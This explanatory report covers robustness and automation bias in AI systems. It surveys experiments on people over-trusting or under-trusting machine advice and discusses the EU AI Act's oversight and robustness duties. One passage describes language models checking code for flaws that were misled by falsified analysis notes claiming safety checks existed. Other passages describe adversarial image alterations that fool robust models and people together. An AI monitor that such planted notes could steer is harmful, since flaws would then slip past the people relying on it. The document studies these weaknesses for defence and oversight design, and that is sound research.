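If a system becomes safer, people will probably use it more. Suppose a medical model makes 10 dangerous errors per million scans, and hospitals use it for 1 million scans a year. Its developers reduce the error rate to 1 per million, and hospitals now trust it with 20 million scans a year. The number of dangerous errors doubles, from 10 to 20 a year.

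Similarly, Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell. Most of the crashes were minor.

But we can't tell from the total number of errors whether patients are worse off, because someone may have read the other 19 million scans before. If doctors read them and made 5 dangerous errors per million, there used to be 95 errors on those scans and 10 on the rest, so the new model reduces the total from 105 to 20. If nobody would have taken the extra scans without the model, the total has doubled from 10 to 20, and the hospital has to weigh the people saved by the extra scans against those harmed by the errors.

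Most cases are somewhere in between. If people use a new system $N$ times, the effect on the number of failures is

$$\text{change in failures}=N\,(r-s\,h)$$

A new system with failure rate $r$ reduces the total number of failures only if $s$ is greater than $r/h$, where $h$ is the failure rate of whatever it replaces and $s$ is the share of its uses that replace something.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 18 per cent of the human rate, so its cars reduce the total number of injury crashes if more than 18 per cent of their miles replace human driving. More than 18 per cent probably do, but the figure of 841 avoided crashes assumes that all of them do. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. If only half of all 271 million miles replaced human driving,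 the cars avoided about 330 injury crashes.

This is only a rough correction. Human taxi drivers also cover many miles without passengers, and those miles disappear too when a robotaxi takes their customers. But some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. Demand is growing, and Waymo gave about 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there so far.

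The same formula applies when developers make a model robust to attack. Going by the scores above, the robust model may make more mistakes on genuine inputs, which raises $r$ wherever attacks are rare. The calculation also assumes that the model works alone, although many safety-critical systems have a human supervisor, whose behaviour may change as the model improves.

### The duty to be robust in European law

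Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working lives. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than researchers do, to mean coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The Act treats resistance to attack as part of cybersecurity, and requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against threats such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples. Fail-safe plans and the human oversight that Article 14 requires could also help in situations that a system's training never covered.

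Article 15 sets no minimum score. This is sensible, because a regulator could learn very little about a medical scanner from a good result on CIFAR-10, but it leaves providers unsure how much robustness is enough. They expected technical standards to supply the details, and delays to those standards were a major reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

The duties were due to start applying in August 2026. Under amendments made that year, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as safety components of electricity and water supplies and systems that prioritise emergency calls. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as many medical devices. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the EU regulates under separate laws, but officials must take the Act's requirements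 into account when they write new rules under those laws.

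## Do people check a dependable machine less?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible and to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Oversight does little good if people stop checking a machine once it works well. Experiments since the 1990s leave little doubt that people sometimes follow a machine when it is wrong. It is harder to show that they do so more often when the machine is more dependable, and nobody seems to have tested this with robust models.

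### Counting the errors

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A radiologist makes a commission error by reporting a tumour that the software wrongly marked, and an omission error by overlooking one that it failed to mark.

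People also make mistakes without machines, so neither count shows bias unless it is compared with a baseline. A stricter measure counts only cases in which someone gave the right answer alone, then saw wrong advice and switched. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold for DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7 per cent, an expert switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that agreed with the AI. In another 29, an expert corrected a wrong answer after seeing correct advice.

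The 7 per cent figure understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If experts received wrong advice after a correct first answer in, say, 150 assessments, the 38 reversals would be 25 per cent of the cases in which a reversal was possible. However, tumour percentages are hard to judge by eye, so the experts might have changed some of these answers even without advice. No group repeated the task without advice to test this.

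For numerical estimates, researchers can also measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

$$w=\frac{F-I}{A-I}$$

Here $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate. A pathologist who first says 20 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues found an average weight of 0.51 on a similar scale. It was 0.48 when the experts had plenty of time and 0.54 under a ten-second countdown. The countdown didn't make reversals more common, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. Experts with more years in the job relied on the AI less.

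Giving advice a weight of about a half can be reasonable. If the advice is as accurate as the expert's own estimate and independent of it, the average of the two is usually more accurate than either.

### When less checking is sensible

Checking takes time, so people should check a good machine less than a bad one. Suppose a doctor's check of an AI reading costs £10, always catches a mistake, and saves £5,000 when it does. Each check saves £50 on average if the machine is wrong once in 100 scans, but only £5, less than the check costs, if it is wrong once in 1,000. A check saves more than it costs only if the machine is wrong more than once in 500 scans.

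Researchers distinguish complacency from justified reliance. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) describe complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than one should, with failures as a result. They point out that moving attention from a reliable machine to other work may be rational. Someone who checks as often as they should will still miss a few failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Some researchers therefore track people's eyes to see how often they look at the machine's display.

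The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as different forms of overlapping problems, in which attention plays the central part. Complacency concerns how someone monitors the machine, while automation bias affects the decisions they make. A pilot who checks every gauge can still show automation bias by trusting the computer when the gauges contradict it.

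### Failures in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on reliability. Forty people flew four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed high or stayed low for some people, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

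After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

This experiment is evidence that predictability makes busy people less watchful, but weaker evidence that high reliability does. It mainly compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and some people in the constant condition had a routine whose reliability was constantly low. Merritt and colleagues, however, describe complacency in the experiment as greatest when reliability was both high and constant.

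Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later tested whether having an aid at all makes people less watchful. Skitka describes what appears to be the same study in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simulator, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always right.

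Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. However, the students with the aid still handled more of the 100 events correctly.

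These students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81 per cent, when it was actually 94. Such underestimates are common, according to research reviewed in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). People may therefore follow a machine because it saves effort, even if they doubt it.

Skitka's experiment compared an aid with no aid, so it can't show what happens as an aid improves. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment that varied reliability. People caught more of the machine's failures when it was less reliable, though they still caught fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies with a simulated flight task and examined reliability together with the complexity of the monitoring, trust and experience. In an earlier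 dissertation, Bailey (2004) concluded that when systems are highly reliable, complex tasks and long experience "may severely impair" people's ability to notice unexpected states. Long experience matters because most laboratory studies last a few hours, while a pilot or radiologist may use the same system for years.

Not every experiment has found that people pay less attention to more reliable automation. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* describes an experiment at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, in which 16 people supervised automation of varying reliability. The researchers expected minds to wander more when the automation was more reliable, but found that mind wandering was independent of reliability. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and mind wandering is not the same as missing a failure.

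### How much the machine does

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues often comes up in this debate, but it concerns the degree of automation, or how much of a task the machine does. At a low degree, a machine might highlight two aircraft that could collide, while at a high degree it might change the course of one itself. Either machine could be reliable or unreliable.

Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people had less work and performed better while the machine worked, but they understood the situation less well and coped worse when it failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

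A more recent experiment varied how much of the task the software did while keeping its reliability the same. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task with 30 potential collisions. For half the students, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the decision to them. For the other half, it resolved the conflicts itself. Both versions dealt with 24 of the 30 (80 per cent) and failed on the same six. Students who had to make the decisions themselves reacted faster to the six missed conflicts.

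### Doctors and nurses who saw wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, assesses an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

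| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns includes both the help from good advice and the harm from bad advice, so it overstates the harm. Sánchez adds that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's treatment depended on the readings. Rarer errors would mislead radiologists less often, but might leave them less prepared for each one. All 27 radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show whether that good start made any difference.

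Sánchez also describes a study of omission errors that did include unaided readings. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71 per cent without prompts to 39 per cent with them. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

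Trials with language models are harder to interpret. In one, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI received advice on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the other half, who received advice without those errors. The trial had no group that worked without advice. Anyone who gives advice some weight will do worse with bad advice than with good, so the result doesn't show that the physicians relied on the model too much.

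Physicians can also be right to rely on a model. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain and asked four questions about the case. The physicians could change their answers after seeing GPT-4's advice. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent among those who saw a white male patient, and from 63 to 80 per cent among those who saw a Black female patient. The trial used only one case and had no group that reconsidered its answers without the advice, but most of the reliance seems to have been justified.

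In another trial led by Goh, physicians seem to have relied on the model too little. According to Sánchez, 50 physicians scored a median of 76 per cent on complex written cases with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have asked it the wrong questions, but the trial tested neither explanation.

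In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. The clinicians accepted 50 per cent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16 per cent of the correct ones. On average, they reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, but often accepted them anyway.

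The machine in this study was wrong more than half the time, and participants learned after each case whether its recommendation had been right. So people can accept a lot of bad advice from a machine even after seeing that it is often wrong. Some participants may have accepted the advice because they didn't know the right answer. The study didn't test whether they could diagnose the cases alone.

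### Does a good start make people careless?

If people check dependable machines less, they should miss more of a machine's later mistakes when its first answers are correct. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and judged whether the figure was correct. The figures supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. For half of the participants, the first three figures were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four of them wrong.

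The first three figures made no meaningful difference to how well people judged the other seven. This is the most direct test of whether early success makes people careless, and the sample was large. But three examples are very few, and a much longer run of correct answers might still have that effect.

Two other factors mattered more. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's let more mistakes through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. People who liked AI and automation missed more errors than sceptics did. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes a week earlier, but only for 1,230 participants. They couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about those people may explain the difference. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

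People caught 82 per cent of wrongly copied digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that could not be recognised without understanding the rules for counting emissions. Nobody did the task without the AI's suggestions, so we cannot tell how many errors people missed because they deferred to the AI and how many because they did not understand the table.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias. It adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. Beck and colleagues' results fit this varied picture better than they fit a simple rule that dependable machines make people careless.

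### Studies that found little or no bias

People may be more careful when they know the work and have a stake in it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Several of the nine tested online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. But thirteen is a small number of studies, and the mammography results show that expertise doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias.

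Specialists have also shown low reliance on AI, including in a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists. The pathologists tested by Rosbach and colleagues crossed the 25 per cent line to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments. Such caution protects doctors from bad advice, but they also lose some of the benefit of good advice.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people defer to algorithms more than to human experts. In three Dutch experiments, participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that gave them reason to doubt it. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert in any of the three. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually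 wary of algorithms, but the two earlier experiments had the same result.

Sánchez describes a similar finding in medicine, where the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. These results suggest that people treat bad advice from a machine much as they treat bad advice from a trusted colleague, so how good an adviser seems may matter more than whether it is a human or a machine.

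### From reliability to robustness

None of these experiments varied how well a model resists attack, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. The claim that robust models increase automation bias is therefore extrapolated from results about reliability, which are mixed.

The 1993 experiment's finding extends most convincingly to corruption robustness. A camera system that works in sunshine and fails in fog is a little like the routine in the experiment whose changing reliability kept people alert. If engineers make the system work equally well in all weather, a driver who is busy with something else may be slower to notice a failure.

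Adversarial robustness might even lead people to check a model more. Most users never knowingly see an attack, so they judge a model by how it handles ordinary inputs, and the robust image models described earlier make more mistakes on those than ordinary models do. People who learned from experience would therefore find the robust model less dependable.

A machine's reputation could affect people's trust more than their experience of using it. In an experiment reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, researchers told people that an aid was 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable, when it was 75 per cent reliable for everyone. People who were told 60 or 75 per cent underestimated its reliability, while those who were told 90 per cent gave more accurate estimates. Calling a model "robust" might likewise raise users' opinion of it before they see it work. First impressions can also last. In *The Influence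 of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people's trust depended on the automation's initial reliability and didn't follow later changes. But a higher opinion doesn't always mean less checking. Skitka's students underrated their aid and followed it anyway.

A direct test would need two models that are equally accurate on ordinary inputs but differ under attack. Researchers would tell only some participants which model was robust, then count how often people in each group abandoned a correct answer for the model's wrong one.

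Robustness could also weaken human checking if managers at, say, a hospital or an airline trust a model enough to let it act by itself where an older one only gave advice. In a study by Griffiths and colleagues, students reacted more slowly to failures when the software did more of the work, even though it was no more reliable.

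## Does weaker checking cancel the gain from a better model?

When a machine improves and people check it less, the total number of mistakes can go up or down. It goes down only if the machine's errors fall by more than the checking weakens.

### How many errors get through?

Suppose a machine is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, and people catch and correct a share $c$ of its errors. The share of cases that still end in an error is

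$$e(1-c)$$

If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and people catch 60 per cent of its errors, 4 per cent of cases end with an uncaught error. The table compares this with more accurate machines that people check less carefully, catching only 20 per cent of the errors.

| Machine's error rate | Share of errors people catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 6% | 20% | 4.8% |
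| 5% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 20% | 1.6% |

If we write 1 for the old machine and 2 for the new one, the new one lets fewer errors through when

$$\frac{e_2}{e_1}<\frac{1-c_1}{1-c_2}$$

In the example, people used to miss 40 per cent of the errors and now miss 80 per cent, so the machine's error rate has to fall by more than half to make up for it. Once the error rate drops below 4 per cent, the new machine is better even if nobody checks it. Weaker checking is therefore most likely to cancel the gain when the improvement is modest.

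The share of errors that people catch can also fall without anyone becoming careless. Suppose half of a machine's errors are like the wrongly copied digits in Beck and colleagues' experiment, of which people caught 82 per cent, and half are like the accounting errors, of which they caught only 31 per cent. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, people catch 56.5 per cent of its errors, and 4.35 per cent of cases end in an error. If engineers then eliminate the copying errors, the machine makes half as many errors, but people catch only 31 per cent of them, so 3.45 per cent of cases still end in an error, only about a fifth fewer than before.

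### What the formula leaves out

People also overrule machines that are right. If they wrongly overrule a share $f$ of correct answers, the total becomes

$$e(1-c)+(1-e)f$$

Suppose people wrongly overrule 5 per cent of the old machine's correct answers, but only 1 per cent of those from the new machine, which errs 6 per cent of the time. The total error rate then falls from 8.5 per cent with the old machine to about 5.7 per cent with the new one, although the simpler formula made the new machine look worse.

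Overruling correct advice can be a serious problem. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people used a model to help them detect lies. They were right 57 per cent of the time with a weak model and 76 per cent of the time with a model that was 90 per cent accurate. The better model helped a lot, but people would have been right more often if they had always followed it.

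Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, found similar caution in data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or a much smaller model. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight they should have. The researchers estimate that giving GPT-4o the right weight would have added another 2.6 points.

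The formula also assumes that people who catch an error can correct it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. People adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time.

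Finally, some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a machine's error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, but the share of its errors that are dangerous rises from one in ten to three in ten. Dangerous errors then rise from 1 to 1.5 per cent of cases.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the trade-off directly by varying the quality of an AI tool. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international maths test, so he knew which choices were correct. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

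He expected recruiters to put in less effort with a better tool, because checking takes work. Suppose a check always gives the right answer, but a recruiter thinks checking is worthwhile only if the tool has more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the tool is wrong 15 per cent of the time, the recruiter checks everything and makes no mistakes. When the tool's error rate falls to 8 per cent, the recruiter stops checking and makes 8 mistakes in every 100 decisions. From there, further improvements to the tool reduce mistakes.

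Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their tool was and let them practise on 12 applications. The table shows his results for the other 32, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| Tool | Tool's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Advice followed | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20 seconds |
| Worse | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 seconds |
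| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The table is poor evidence that a worse tool leads to better decisions. If the two imperfect tools were equally helpful, a gap of 1 point or more would still arise by chance about half the time. Dell'Acqua also scored the decisions on a ten-point scale that included the recruiters' confidence. On that scale, recruiters with the worse tool scored 7.37 and those with the better tool 7.16, a difference of borderline statistical significance. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time recruiters spent but not for their accuracy.

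The experiment is better evidence that weaker checking can cancel an improvement. The better tool made 10 fewer mistakes per 100 applications, but the recruiters who used it were no more accurate. Dell'Acqua's figures imply that any true gain in their accuracy was probably no more than about 2 percentage points.

It's harder to tell how many of the tools' errors the recruiters caught. The averages imply that they caught about half of the better tool's errors and 95 per cent of the worse tool's, but the second figure is hard to believe because the recruiters were right only 72 per cent of the time on their own. The tools' accuracy on the 32 applications may have differed from the advertised figures.

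Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead used the same numbers to argue for taking people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The better tool would have been right 85 per cent of the time if the recruiters had left it alone, but their interventions reduced this to 74 per cent. He also pointed out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. For example, they described one tool as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", which may have influenced how hard people worked. He expected the difference in effort to replicate, but not the difference in accuracy.

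People sometimes add more than these recruiters did. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing court cases that one side can win because the other never responded. Reviewers caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they generally did better with the assistant than either people or the assistant did alone.

Incident records can't settle the question because they leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong, so they can't show whether errors became more or less common per use. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) used three language models to label 1,339 reported AI incidents. Over-reliance accounted for a sustained share of them over a decade in which AI improved enormously.

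### When someone looks for the remaining errors

An average error rate understates the danger from attackers, who look for the cases the machine still gets wrong. Even a few attackers can cancel much of the gain from a better model. With the machine that errs on 2 per cent of inputs, people catch a fifth of the errors, so errors on 1.6 per cent of inputs get through. If attackers supply 5 per cent of the inputs and fool the machine 60 per cent of the time, its overall error rate rises to 4.9 per cent. If people still catch a fifth of the errors, those on 3.9 per cent of inputs get through, almost as many as with the original machine. More get through if the attackers also choose errors that people are likely to miss.

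### Do people and robust models make the same mistakes?

A human check is most useful when people are right about the cases the machine gets wrong. Robust training could make the check less useful by making a model's errors more like a person's. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, tested this on sketches, silhouettes and distorted photographs. Their measure, error consistency, is zero if a person and a model get the same pictures wrong only as often as chance predicts, and 100 per cent if they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures.

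Adversarial training raised the error consistency between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 17.9 to about 24 per cent. Suppose a person and a model are each right about a share $a$ of pictures, and their error consistency is $\kappa$. The person will be right about a share $a(1-\kappa)$ of the pictures that the model gets wrong. If both are 80 per cent accurate, adversarial training lowers this share from 66 to 61 per cent. If their errors were independent, it would be 80 per cent. Robust training therefore makes the check slightly less independent, but most of the overlap in their errors was there without it.

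Models still fail differently from people. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that models and people made substantially different errors, though some models trained on very large datasets came closer to people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found that no model's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched one another's. More robustness doesn't seem to close the gap. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 additional robust models on images designed to make models disagree. The models that resisted attacks better did not agree with people significantly more often.

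Deliberate attacks are more worrying. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs to fool either ordinary or robust networks. They then showed people each photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. Alterations designed for ordinary networks barely affected people's answers. With the strongest alterations designed for a robust network, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original category. When a picture was altered to look like a particular wrong category, people picked that category 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance.

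The effect was much the same for viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, so a brief glimpse doesn't explain it. But the alterations were large by the standards of robustness tests. If spread evenly over the photograph, the strongest would change each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, whereas the usual test on such photographs allows 4.

Bartoldson and colleagues used smaller alterations, of up to 8 steps, on much smaller pictures. Their figures imply that people correctly classified about 64 per cent of the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled their robust model. For roughly 280 of the 2,629, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the model. The raters were three members of the research team and GPT-4, so this is only a rough estimate.

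Suppose attacks always fool an ordinary model, and people misjudge 5 per cent of the pictures that fool it. If people carefully check every picture, 5 per cent of attacks get past both the model and the person. Attacks fool the robust model only 26.3 per cent of the time, but 9.5 per cent get past both, because its remaining errors are harder for people to spot. If people check only one picture in five, 81 per cent of attacks get through with the ordinary model and about 23 per cent with the robust one. The robust model lets fewer attacks through unless people check more than about 94 per cent of the pictures, and few organisations would use a model if they had to check that many.

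Shared evidence can also mislead people who do check. A doctor who notices a shadow on a scan may feel surer when the software flags the same shadow, even though it has added nothing new. Kong and colleagues showed that someone who counts evidence twice in this way can become less accurate when the AI improves. The loss can be small. Suppose a person is right 84.1 per cent of the time alone and already has 80 per cent of the AI's evidence. By Kong and colleagues' formula, replacing an AI that is 56 per cent accurate with one that is 65 per cent accurate lowers the person's accuracy from 84.0 to 83.5 per cent.

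### What makes people check?

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways to make people think for themselves, such as having them wait for the advice. Together, the three designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer might struggle to keep them in use. People who decide first can still use good advice. The physicians in the chest-pain trial by Goh and colleagues answered before they saw GPT-4's advice, and became more accurate after seeing it.

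Making people answer for their decisions can help too. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. In the 1998 cockpit study that Geisler and colleagues cited, pilots who felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation. But the researchers did not assign that feeling at random, and more careful pilots may feel more accountable. The bonus offered by Beck and colleagues had no clear effect, so money is not a reliable substitute for accountability.

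A third option is to plant errors that the organisation already knows about. Airports do this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The case for it comes partly from a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched cluttered pictures for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. People checking a machine that rarely errs are also looking for a rare target.

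Suppose a machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and people catch only four of them. If the organisation adds 80 planted errors and this raises the catch rate to 60 per cent, eight real errors get through instead of 16, but people have 80 more cases to check. The 60 per cent is a guess, because Wolfe's experiment involved no AI advice. Even if planted errors don't make people more alert, they are still worth having because they let the organisation measure $c$, which few organisations know.

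Finally, a second AI could do the checking without getting bored, but it can still defer to another machine. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an automatic code-analysis program, some of which had been falsified. When a note falsely claimed that the code contained a safety check, the share of real flaws the models detected fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms in the notes never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models were much more likely to dispute them.

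Telling the models to treat the notes sceptically did not work reliably. A separate step that compared each note with the code worked better. When the notes gave false assurances, this step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but another model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

Using several copies of the same AI adds little. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested teams of language models on the card game Hanabi. In one set of tests, three copies of a model were worth only 1.08 to 1.51 independent observers. A checking model therefore needs different evidence, or at least a separate look at the original evidence, rather than just the first model's conclusion.

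### Article 14 and its critics

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out the duty to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

Awareness is a weak remedy on its own. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew roughly how often theirs would. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act places the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias only on providers. The hospital or agency that uses the system must appoint competent overseers, but has no such duty to make them aware of the bias. The provider controls the design of the screen, but the user decides how many cases each person must check in an hour.

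The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a machine, a regulator has to know what the right decision was, and often nobody does. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. The standards could also require organisations to plant test cases with known answers.

Ben Green made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting its owners blame the overseer when it fails. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before it starts using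 the algorithm.

The experiments support Green's demand for evidence better than they support a general claim that oversight fails. Reviewers of default judgments caught most of the assistant's mistakes, while recruiters made a good tool's results worse. An agency can't tell in advance which group its staff will resemble, so it has to test them.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work. If each person catches 60 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, 16 per cent get past both, compared with 40 per cent for one person. But people's errors overlap. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* also compared groups of three less accurate human readers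 with groups of three more accurate ones. If errors were independent, all three readers should have been wrong together 2.7 to 46 times less often in the more accurate groups, but they were wrong together only 1.6 to 3.8 times less often. Two officers who compare the same blurred photograph with the same lookalike may well make the same mistake.

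## Can people hide from recognition systems that are robust?

Having two officers check a match may protect someone the software has confused with somebody else, but it doesn't help a person who wants to avoid being recognized at all, such as a demonstrator whom the police could identify from a photograph. People have tried altering the pictures they post online, covering or painting their faces, and wearing clothes with patterns meant to confuse cameras. How well these methods work depends partly on when the recognition happens, because anyone who keeps a picture can try again later with better software.

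### From a face to a list of numbers

*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages of face recognition. The software finds a face in the picture, lines it up using landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, turns it into a list of numbers, and compares this list with stored ones. The neural network that produces the list is trained to give similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for different people.

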